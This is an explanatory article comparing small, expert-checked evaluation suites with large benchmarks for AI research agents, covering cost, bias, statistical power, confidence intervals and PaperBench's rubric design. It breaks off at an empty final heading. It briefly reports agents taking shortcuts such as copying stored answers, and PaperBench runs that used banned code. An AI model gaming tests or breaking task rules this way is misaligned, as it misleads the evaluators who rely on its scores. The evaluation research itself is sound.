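# Small, rigorous evaluation sets versus large benchmarks for AI research agents

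## The claim that a few well-checked tasks can be enough

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research work, such as replicating a published paper or running experiments, with little or no human help. It combines a large language model, which produces text and computer code, with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and information and turns its outputs into actions. An agent with a web browser, a code editor and a computer can read a paper, write and run the code for an experiment, inspect the results and draw a conclusion. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure how well agents do this work.

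Older benchmarks for language models often contain thousands of short questions. Benchmarks for research agents often contain between five and fifty long tasks, and experts build each one by hand. These experts argue that a few carefully checked tasks give more information than many unchecked ones. Critics reply that so few tasks cannot separate agents of similar ability or represent research as a whole. Much of the disagreement depends on how people want to use the score.

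### How people test a research agent

The AI company Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. One attempt at a task is a run (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). A grader determines whether the run succeeded, or how far it got. The grader may be a test program, another language model or a person. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including every output, tool call and intermediate result.

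*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from recent conference papers. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation code and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the new method the paper proposed. The agent receives the remaining code, a written goal and the older methods' scores, and has to devise a method that beats them. One task is to improve a tokenizer for materials science, which splits scientific text into the pieces a language model processes. The agent has 12 hours and $10 for model fees. The grader then runs the paper's own evaluation code on the agent's work.

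The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore average several runs. *DeltaScience* (DeltaScience Team, 2026), a set of tasks from working scientists and industrial laboratories, averages five runs within each task and then averages across tasks. The score measures the model and its scaffold together. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as this pair, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

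### What one task costs

Someone can write a multiple-choice question in minutes, and a model can answer it in seconds. Research tasks take much longer. The time limits in DeltaScience range from 1 to 48 hours, with a median of 8. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask agents to rediscover published findings. For their core set, they accepted only papers whose main experiments finish within 24 hours on modest hardware.

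Computing costs vary widely between benchmarks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi and colleagues list about $4 a run for CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code of published studies, and about $123 for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. The most expensive on their list is PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimated $400 in model fees for one 12-hour run and another $66 for a language model to grade it. At those prices, three runs on each of its twenty papers cost about $28,000 for a single agent. Lupidi and colleagues cite this expense as one reason researchers struggle to do enough runs for statistically significant results.

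Expert time is even scarcer. Starace and colleagues worked with one of each paper's original authors to write its rubric, a list of requirements the grader uses to judge a replication attempt. Each rubric took an expert several full days of work, spread over weeks of review and revision, and the team found it hard to train other people to write them well. At five working days each, 2,400 rubrics would take one expert about fifty years. Grading one attempt by hand also takes a person tens of hours.

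*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to extend published studies in new directions, and the way its tasks were built shows why building one takes days. For each task, a domain expert first reran the original code to confirm that it reproduced the paper's results. The expert then programmed the extension as a reference solution, recorded its results, and wrote the agent's instructions. At least one other author validated the solution, and several authors revised the instructions until they were unambiguous.

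Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wanted the tasks in *CORE-Bench* to be realistically hard for an agent, but the benchmark had to be much easier to build than to solve. Checking whether one paper's results can be reproduced may take a few hours, so they judged it impractical to check about a hundred papers from scratch. Instead, they drew on CodeOcean, a site that hosts packages of code and data known to rerun with little effort.

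Selection then shrinks the pool further. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers, cut them to 90 with automatic filters, and chose 5 by hand. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 tasks and kept 20 "to ensure tractability and accuracy". *ResearchGym* says suites of this type "emphasize depth over breadth and therefore remain small".

Larger suites include *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026), which has 75 tasks made from recorded sessions of researchers working with agents on their own projects, and *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), which combines eleven benchmarks into more than 2,400 problems. RE-Bench has only seven environments. Human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them, according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), so testers can compare agents with people.

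| Suite | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | Solve open-ended research-engineering problems | Zhang and colleagues |
| RExBench | 12 | Extend a published study | Edwards and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 | Replicate a paper from scratch | Starace and colleagues |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | Match or beat the best published result | Lupidi and colleagues |
| FIRE-Bench | 40 | Rediscover a published finding | Wang and colleagues |
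| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | Rerun a paper's code and report its results | Siegel and colleagues |
| DeltaScience | 65 | Deliver a usable scientific calculation, design or analysis | DeltaScience Team |
| ARE-bench | 75 | Carry out one request within an ongoing project | Lin and colleagues |
| AstaBench | over 2,400 | Various, from literature search to whole projects | Bragg and colleagues |

These counts are not directly comparable. In AstaBench, 1,000 of the problems come from one collection of data-science coding problems, and only 100 require a whole research project from idea to report. A single PaperBench task has dozens or hundreds of separately graded requirements.

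### Validity, reliability and bias

A driving test held in an empty car park can have high reliability, meaning that a learner would get much the same mark from another examiner on another day. It would still have low validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure, because the learner never has to deal with traffic. If the marking sheet also leaves out the use of mirrors, careless learners will score too high. That is a bias, an error that stays the same however many more tests of the same kind the examiners hold. A hundred more laps of the car park would make the mark steadier but would not correct the low validity or the bias.

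The dispute over suite size is about whether sampling error or bias is the worse problem. Small suites have more sampling error because their scores depend more on which tasks happened to be included. Advocates of small suites think that large benchmarks have more bias.

### The premises in favour

The first argument for small suites is that experts can check every task thoroughly. With twelve tasks, they can solve each one themselves, confirm that the instructions are sufficient, and try to break the grader. Before releasing an ARE-bench task, Lin and colleagues test its grader on up to three pieces of work: the original agent's output where they have it, an empty submission, which should score near zero, and a fabricated submission that looks complete but has false content, which should score well below real attempts. Human reviewers then check each task. A team could in principle do the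 same for 2,400 tasks, but few could pay for it.

With only a few tasks, people can also read every run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an approach that relies on such reading, in which researchers give agents a few long tasks in real settings and analyse the results qualitatively. Reading exposes faults that a score alone hides. Anthropic mentions an agent that "failed" an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. Reading every run quickly becomes harder as the number of agents grows, however. Edwards and colleagues ran twelve agents five times on each of twelve tasks, for a total of 720 runs. Among the runs that finished with wrong numbers, they closely studied only those by the two best agents.

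A third premise is that long tasks provide more information than short ones. An agent that replicates a paper makes hundreds of decisions, and a detailed rubric records many of them. Starace and colleagues therefore write that focusing on the number of papers "can be misleading", and Edwards and colleagues defend their twelve tasks as complex and "carrying signal". The benefit is smaller when the requirements within a task are strongly correlated. If an agent misreads a paper at the start, it may fail fifty requirements for that one reason, and those failures provide little more information than a single failure would.

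The claim rests mainly on the premise that errors in tasks do not average out. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in ten. An agent that really succeeds on 40 percent of tasks will score about 46 percent, whether the benchmark has twenty tasks or twenty thousand. Adding tasks makes the score more precise but leaves it about six points too high. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a work on shared infrastructure for testing agents, makes the related point that repeated sampling cannot lower the rate at which a grader accepts wrong work. Random mistakes in both directions are less harmful because they partly cancel. The damage comes from faults that many tasks share, such as a shortcut that lets an agent pass without doing the work.

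A few tasks are enough to detect a large difference between two agents. Suppose one agent solves ten tasks that the other fails, and the reverse never happens. Two equally good agents would produce a result that lopsided by luck only about once in 500 cases.

These premises support the claim that a small suite is a better guide than a large benchmark when the large benchmark's shared faults exceed the small suite's sampling error and the decision depends on a large difference. Neither condition is guaranteed. Small size alone doesn't satisfy the first, because a small suite that nobody has checked has shared faults as well as sampling error.

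### The premises against

Critics first object that small evaluation sets have low statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Successive versions of an agent often differ by a few percentage points, while each task in a twelve-task suite is worth more than eight points. Edwards and colleagues concede that RExBench may not reliably separate models of very similar ability. Results also vary randomly between runs, and an early survey, *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* (2024), warned that this is a much larger problem for small, complex evaluation sets than for big ones.

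The next objection is that a few tasks cover too little of research, which includes searching the literature, choosing questions, designing studies, cleaning data and writing, in fields from sociology to plasma physics. An agent may do one of these things well and another badly, so Bragg and colleagues made AstaBench broad. Restrictions that make grading more trustworthy can narrow coverage further, because the tasks that experts can verify are not typical of research. Siegel and colleagues included only code that runs in under 45 minutes and gives stable results. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are clearer and fuller than those a human researcher would normally get, so their tasks leave out the trial and error of turning a vague idea into an experiment.

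*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that small subsets picked from a large benchmark predict the full score well for models similar to those already tested, but much less well for stronger models, which are usually the ones of interest.

A small suite also depends heavily on its builders' choices. If a team picks five tasks out of ninety, swapping one changes a fifth of the test. *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* raised the sharper concern that the people who develop an agent often also write the tasks and score the results by hand. Builders can reduce this risk by getting outside review and by fixing their rule for selecting tasks before they test any agent.

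Small suites may also saturate quickly, meaning that the best agents all score near the maximum and the suite no longer separates them. Once the leading agents solve ten of twelve tasks, only two remain to tell them apart. Replacing the solved tasks takes more weeks of expert labour, and in the meantime the old solutions may enter the training data of new models.

### Four uses of a result

Builders of small suites often call their results actionable, meaning that someone can base a decision on them. Zhang and colleagues observe that the evidence an evaluation needs depends on its purpose, and that four purposes in particular need different evidence.

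One use of an evaluation is to estimate an agent's level of ability. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. For this use, a result is actionable if the estimate's full margin of error lies on one side of the threshold that triggers a decision. Estimating ability is demanding because the tasks must represent the work in question, the grader's scores must be accurate in absolute terms, and any bias directly shifts the estimate.

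Ranking agents, for example to decide which to buy, is easier in one respect. The DeltaScience Team explains that when two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks affects both and largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, so a comparison can be reliable even when each agent's own level is uncertain. But the agents must work under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 32-hour human result in RE-Bench is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not one 32-hour attempt. A ranking is good enough to act on when the order would probably hold on new tasks and runs, and the gap is big enough to justify any difference in price.

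A development team more often wants to know whether a recent edit to the scaffold helped or hurt. The team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and a lenient grader does little harm if it is equally lenient to both. To use the result to decide whether to keep or undo the edit, the team has to know the smallest change its suite can reliably detect. If a suite can only detect drops of twenty points or more, a result of "no difference" is no evidence against a drop of five.

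The remaining purpose is to find out why an agent fails, which depends least on the number of tasks. One transcript is enough to establish that a failure occurs, but not how often. Edwards and colleagues investigated failures by giving the agent hints, first telling it where to look and then guiding it step by step. An agent that succeeds after the first hint probably had trouble navigating the code. Lin and colleagues link every checklist item to a type of research activity, so a failed item points to a particular weakness, such as running experiments or analyzing results. A diagnosis is actionable when it identifies something a person can fix, such as a missing tool, a confusing instruction or a problem with the grader.

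## What statistics says about few good tasks and many flawed ones

A large benchmark with faulty tasks can give a poor estimate of an agent's ability and still rank two agents correctly. A small, sound suite can estimate ability well but get the ranking wrong. A few formulas show when each happens and how many tasks a given decision needs.

### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose an agent solves a randomly chosen task of some kind with probability p, its true success rate. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The score of a single task then averages p. It lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent tasks divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the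 typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent, a 40-task evaluation has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit and treats the agent's average over that unseen population as the quantity to estimate. Small research suites fit this assumption poorly because their builders usually pick the tasks by hand. For such a suite, the formula gives the error of a random sample of the same size and leaves out any bias that the builders' preferences may add.

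### Adding the bias

Let b be the bias, the amount by which a suite's average score would miss the true rate even with unlimited tasks. Any single measurement then misses the truth by b plus a random part that averages zero. When one squares that sum and takes the average, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

mean squared error = b² + variance

The square root of the mean squared error is the typical total error. More tasks shrink the variance and leave b² where it was.

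Suppose again that an agent's true success rate is 80 percent. The large suite has 1,000 tasks, but the grader rejects correct answers in 10 percent of them. The small suite has 40 tasks, all sound. The agent can pass only the sound 90 percent of the large suite, so its expected score there is 72 percent, a bias of −8 points. The standard error is only 1.4 points, but combining it with the bias gives a typical error of √(8² + 1.4²), or about 8.1 points. The small suite has no such bias, and its typical error is 6.3 points.

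The large suite is more misleading than the small one. A 95 percent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 percent of cases, extends about two standard errors either side of the score. On the large suite it would typically run from 69 to 75 percent and miss the true rate. On the small suite it would typically run from 68 to 92 percent, a wide range that includes the true rate.

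About 25 sound tasks would be as accurate as the large suite, since their standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. They would also be as accurate as a flawed suite of a million tasks, because adding tasks reduces sampling error but not bias.

The result depends on the share of faulty tasks. If only 5 percent of the 1,000 tasks reject correct answers, the large suite's typical error falls to 4.2 points, and a small suite needs about 90 sound tasks to match it. The 40-task suite matches the large one when just under 8 percent of the large suite's tasks are faulty. Real flaw rates vary widely between benchmarks, so this formula alone cannot settle the dispute.

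### Ranking two agents on the same flawed tasks

Suppose a second agent has a true rate of 70 percent. On the large suite, both agents lose a tenth of their successes to flawed tasks and score about 72 and 63 percent, so the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9.

Whether a gap of that size could be luck depends on the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. On the large suite, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the expected gap is 4.3 times that, which chance alone almost never produces. On the small suite, the expected gap is the full 10 points, but the standard error is 9.6 points, so the gap is only about 1.0 standard error. The weaker agent would tie or beat the stronger one in roughly 18 percent of such comparisons.

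The suite that gave the worse estimate of ability therefore gives a much better ranking. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 290 sound tasks rather than 40.

### When more tasks strengthen the wrong conclusion

The flaws in that example did little damage because they affected both agents alike, but a shortcut can help one agent and not the other. Suppose the stronger agent has a true success rate of 80 percent and the weaker one 77 percent. Fifteen percent of the tasks contain a shortcut, such as a stored answer to copy, and only the weaker agent takes it. The stronger agent still scores 80 percent. The weaker agent scores 100 percent on the tasks with the shortcut and 77 percent on the rest, for an average of about 80.5 percent.

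The weaker agent now has the higher expected score, and adding more tasks of the same kind makes it more likely to rank first. The table gives the chance that the stronger agent scores higher, using the bell-curve approximation and ignoring exact ties.

| Tasks | Sound suite | Suite with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 21% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | under 1% |

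Forty sound tasks are not much better than a coin toss at identifying the better of two agents this close. Adding tasks makes the sound suite more reliable, but makes the flawed suite more likely to rank the weaker agent first. Given these two rates, this reversal happens only if at least 13 percent of the flawed suite's tasks contain a shortcut. If the true gap were smaller, a lower percentage would be enough.

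A benchmark's faults therefore distort rankings mainly when they affect some agents more than others. Ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys often affect all agents almost equally. Shortcuts and leaked answers are more likely to distort rankings, because agents differ in how readily they exploit them and in what their training data contained.

### Checking a random sample of a large suite

Bias is harmful largely because nobody knows its size. If experts check a random 100 of the 1,000 tasks and find that 10 reject correct answers, they can divide the measured 72 percent by 0.9 to recover the true 80 percent. The correction is uncertain because a sample of 100 gives the flaw rate only to within about 3 points. Even so, the corrected score has a typical error of about 3.1 points, which is half the error from the 40 sound tasks and about what 165 sound tasks would give.

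This remedy works better for short questions that an expert can check in minutes than for research tasks that each take hours or days. The correction also assumes that the faulty tasks are otherwise typical and reject every correct answer. It wouldn't remove the effect of the shortcut, which varies by agent.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests a more general version of the idea, called prediction-powered inference. A language model grades every piece of work, and people grade a random subset. The analyst estimates the model's bias from the differences between the two sets of grades on that subset, then uses the estimate to correct the result for the whole collection.

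In simulations, statistical tests on a language model's uncorrected grades produced false positives even when the model agreed closely with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The corrected tests kept false positives near the intended 5 percent, as long as people graded a random subset.

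However, the gain in precision was modest. If the model's grades account for 40 percent of the variation in human grades, adding them is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, so forty expert grades would be as informative as sixty. If they account for less than 20 percent, Arawjo considers the model too poor a judge to use. Thousands of model grades can extend a small set of careful human grades, but the human set still limits the precision.

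### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real difference that an evaluation has a given chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting. That chance is called the evaluation's power.

An analyst who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate reports a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time. To be detected 80 percent of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes the minimum detectable effect 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

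For two agents that each solve about half the tasks, with one run per task, that standard error is √(2 × 0.25 / n). In the table, "unpaired" means the analyst compares only the two overall scores. The last column, which the next subsection explains, assumes a task-by-task comparison and a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' scores. ResearchCodeBench, a suite drawn from recent machine-learning papers, has 212 coding problems, and the row for 212 treats them as independent.

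| Tasks | Suite of that size | Smallest detectable difference, unpaired | Same, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | RExBench | 57 points | 40 points |
| 20 | PaperBench, AIRS-Bench | 44 points | 31 points |
| 45 | CORE-Bench Hard | 30 points | 21 points |
| 212 | ResearchCodeBench | 14 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | (large benchmark) | 6 points | 4 points |

These figures apply to tasks scored as pass or fail. Partial credit usually varies less, so a suite with graded rubrics can detect somewhat smaller differences. The bell-curve approximation is rough for the smallest suites, but a more exact calculation would still show that they can reliably detect only large differences. With twelve tasks and an unpaired comparison, an evaluator can expect to distinguish an agent that solves 21 percent of such tasks from one that solves 79 percent, but not to detect a much smaller gap.

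Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach statistical significance. Suppose two agents really differ by 10 points and an evaluator compares their overall scores on twelve tasks. The chance of a significant result is about 8 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate. The observed gap has to reach about 40 points to count as significant, so any significant difference will look at least four times as large as it really is. A team that reports only its significant results from such a suite will publish inflated improvements.

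### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference within each task before averaging. The variance of such a difference is

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

When both agents have the same variance and their scores correlate at r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. At those correlations, pairing would reduce the minimum detectable effect by 16 to 45 percent without adding tasks.

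Miller shows the benefit of careful comparison with two fictional models, "Dreadnought" and "Galleon". Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third, so a reader might pick Dreadnought even though Galleon's lead is the only one that chance cannot easily explain. Galleon's lead comes from 5,000 questions, and its paired interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. One of Dreadnought's leads comes from only 164 questions, and its interval runs from a lead of 7.2 points to a deficit of 1.0. The other comes from 250 problems translated into several languages, and its interval also includes zero.

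Even with pairing, the 40-task suite from the earlier example is too small to distinguish the agents with success rates of 80 and 70 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing increases the gap between them from 1.0 standard error to about 1.5, which is still below the 1.96 needed.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, only those that one agent solves and the other fails help show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all of them favour the same agent, whichever it is, is then 1 in 16 for five tasks and 1 in 32 for six. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the standard exact test therefore needs at least six wins for one agent, even if the other has none. A six-task lead is 50 percentage points in a suite of twelve tasks but 0.6 points in a suite of 1,000. Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p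 test, a slightly less strict version under which five wins without a loss are enough.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

A score varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so it matters which ones the suite contains, and the same agent may pass or fail the same task on different runs. If V is the variance between tasks in the agent's true success rate, W is the average variance between runs of one task, and K is the number of runs per task, then

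variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. Miller works through a case in which an agent's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. Unlimited runs would reduce it by two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

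In Miller's example of a paired comparison on 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Through an arithmetic slip, Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two agents' true rates. It should be 1/12 if each agent's true rate has a variance of 1/12 between questions and the two rates correlate at 0.5. The correct value gives minimum detectable effects of about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

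The same slip affects Miller's better-known advice that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from Miller's calculation that detecting a 3-point difference with 80 percent power takes 969 questions. The correct variance gives about 730. The calculation also assumes that scores contain no run-to-run randomness. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can remove this randomness by using the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. A research agent that works for hours provides no such probability, and with one pass-or-fail run per task, otherwise the same assumptions require about 3,600 tasks.

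For a suite of 20 tasks, Miller's assumptions give a minimum detectable effect of about 40 points with one run per task, 24 points with five runs and 18 points with unlimited runs. (The first figure is larger than the 31 points in the table because the agents' true rates are assumed to correlate at 0.5, and random variation in single runs weakens the correlation between their observed scores.) One run on each of 100 different tasks would also give 18 points, so if the tasks are equally sound, a budget of 100 runs per agent can achieve as much as unlimited runs on 20 tasks. Research evaluations often don't have 100 equally sound tasks available, and the budget can then only be spent on repeating the tasks they have.

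The value of repeated runs also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed tasks in the suite, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar tasks. The choice of tasks adds no error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so enough runs can make that estimate as precise as desired. Two systems may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

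Repeated runs can establish whether an edit helped on a team's own twelve tasks, but they soon stop adding information about whether it will help users with other tasks. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together. The model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

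### When related items count as fewer

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one text or several coding problems from one paper. The design effect measures how much correlation within these groups increases the variance of a score.

Take a group of m items, each with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains m terms of size v and m(m − 1) terms of size ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average, (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The first factor is what independent items would give, so the second is the design effect:

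design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Twenty papers with ten problems each make 200 items. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 items give the same precision as about 54 independent ones. At that correlation, writing more problems for the same twenty papers can never raise the effective sample size above 20/0.3, or about 67.

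The correction is often large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three popular benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it grew by a tenth. A large benchmark's statistical advantage over a small suite can therefore be smaller than its number of questions suggests, though all three remain far larger than any suite of hand-built research tasks.

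Repeated runs of one task are also related items, but analysts sometimes count them as separate tasks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models with strategic games, reports intervals calculated with and without allowing for trials that shared the same game and conditions. Allowing for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the trials provided roughly as much information as one-seventeenth as many independent trials.

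Five runs on each of twelve tasks make 60 runs. If difficulty is evenly spread, as Miller assumes, the correlation (ρ) between runs of the same task is 1/3, and the 60 runs provide about as much information as one run on each of 26 independent tasks. Real agents may be more consistent. When Arawjo had six models answer the questions in nine short benchmarks five times each, the typical correlation was about 0.75. At that level, the 60 runs would provide only as much information as 15 tasks run once each, slightly more than the original twelve.

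### Intervals that are too narrow for small suites

The usual 95 percent interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this method, provided the number of questions is large.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that specialized benchmarks are often too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem. They tested these intervals on simulated evaluations, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard "95 percent" intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions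 they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95 percent.

The standard interval fails partly because its formula uses the measured rate in place of the unknown true rate. If an agent solves all twelve tasks in a suite, its measured rate is 100 percent, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent. That interval leaves no room for failure, though an agent that sometimes fails could also solve all twelve tasks.

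The Wilson interval avoids this. It keeps every possible true rate for which the measured rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from that possible rate. With z = 1.96 and a measured rate of q, solving for the two end points gives

centre = (q + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)

If an agent solves 10 of 12 tasks, q is 83.3 percent and the standard error is 10.8 points. The standard interval runs from 62 to 104 percent, although a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The Wilson interval runs from 55 to 95 percent. For an agent that solves all 12 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 76 to 100 percent.

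Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts by treating every true success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution. For 10 successes and 2 failures, this again gives 55 to 95 percent. Using either interval shows the suite's imprecision but doesn't reduce it.

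Other work supports the Wilson interval with small reservations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, with as few as three runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95 percent, the Wilson interval contained the true rate only 89 percent of the time. That paper prefers the related Agresti-Coull interval, which is slightly wider and always contained the true rate at least 92.5 percent of the time.

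Choosing a method is harder for grouped questions and paired comparisons. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped benchmarks, even Miller's adjusted standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave close to 95 percent coverage at every size. For comparing two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the models' results. They concede that the standard methods are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but decline to name a number of questions above which this is so. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks.

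Arawjo later ran a broader set of simulations, confirming the main complaint but disputing one of the remedies. Standard intervals contained the true rate only 69 percent of the time with 15 tasks and 91 percent with 100, while Wilson intervals stayed close to 95 percent at both sizes. The simulated success rates included values as extreme as 2 and 98 percent, where the standard method performs worst. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, the standard intervals contained the true rate 85 percent of the time with 15 tasks and 95 percent with 100. The problem is therefore most serious for very small suites on which agents solve almost no tasks, as is often the case when a suite is new, or almost all of them, as often happens later.

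For paired pass-or-fail results, Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The Bonett-Price interval uses a simple formula that adds one to each count of tasks that only one agent solved. In its worst case, it contained the true difference 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the Bayesian method, and it gave fewer false alarms. The Bayesian method also became less reliable above about 125 tasks. These differences are small compared with the failure of the standard interval, and both methods are defensible for a suite of a few dozen tasks.

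Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, because below that size it is hard to control false alarms without losing most of the power to detect real differences. RE-Bench, with seven tasks, and RExBench, with twelve, are both below that minimum.

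## PaperBench and its 8,316 requirements from twenty papers

PaperBench directly tests the argument that one long task can provide as much information as many short ones. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI divided the replication of twenty machine-learning papers into 8,316 requirements. The grader marks each requirement separately, so an agent's score combines thousands of judgements from only twenty papers.

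### From paper to submission

The PaperBench team started with papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) highlighted in 2024 as Spotlights or Orals. A language model screened out papers that lacked substantial experiments or depended on several linked machines, closed models, newly collected human data or details missing from the text. It also removed papers whose authors seemed unlikely to collaborate because of commercial or national restrictions. The team drew papers at random from the rest, read them for problems the filters had missed, and contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help. The chosen papers cover 12 of the conference's topics, but the selection process favoured clearly described work that fits on one machine, so agents may do worse on machine-learning research in general.

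Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement. Where the paper was unclear, the author's clarifications went into an addendum for the agent. The rubric is a tree. Its root is the replication of the whole paper, and each branch splits into narrower requirements. The engineers kept splitting until an expert who knew the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and they have three types:

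- Code Development: the agent's code appears to implement something correctly (3,674 leaves).
- Execution: a particular step actually ran (4,076 leaves).
- Result Match: the output agrees with a finding in the paper (566 leaves).

The agent receives the paper and the addendum but not the rubric. In the first experiments, it had 12 hours and a computer with one GPU. It could browse the internet freely, but Starace and colleagues banned the authors' code and any other replication because they wanted to measure whether agents can build the experiments from scratch. A program searched the logs for banned web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Ten of 646 runs had broken the rule, and the team gave those runs a score of zero.

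The agent must submit a script that produces all of its results. After the attempt, the testers copy the agent's files to a fresh machine and run the script, so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. A submission without the script fails every Execution and Result Match leaf. The testers allowed each script 12 hours, but the average run took only 5.5 minutes, which suggests that most agents attempted only a small part of the original experiments.

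### How the marks add up

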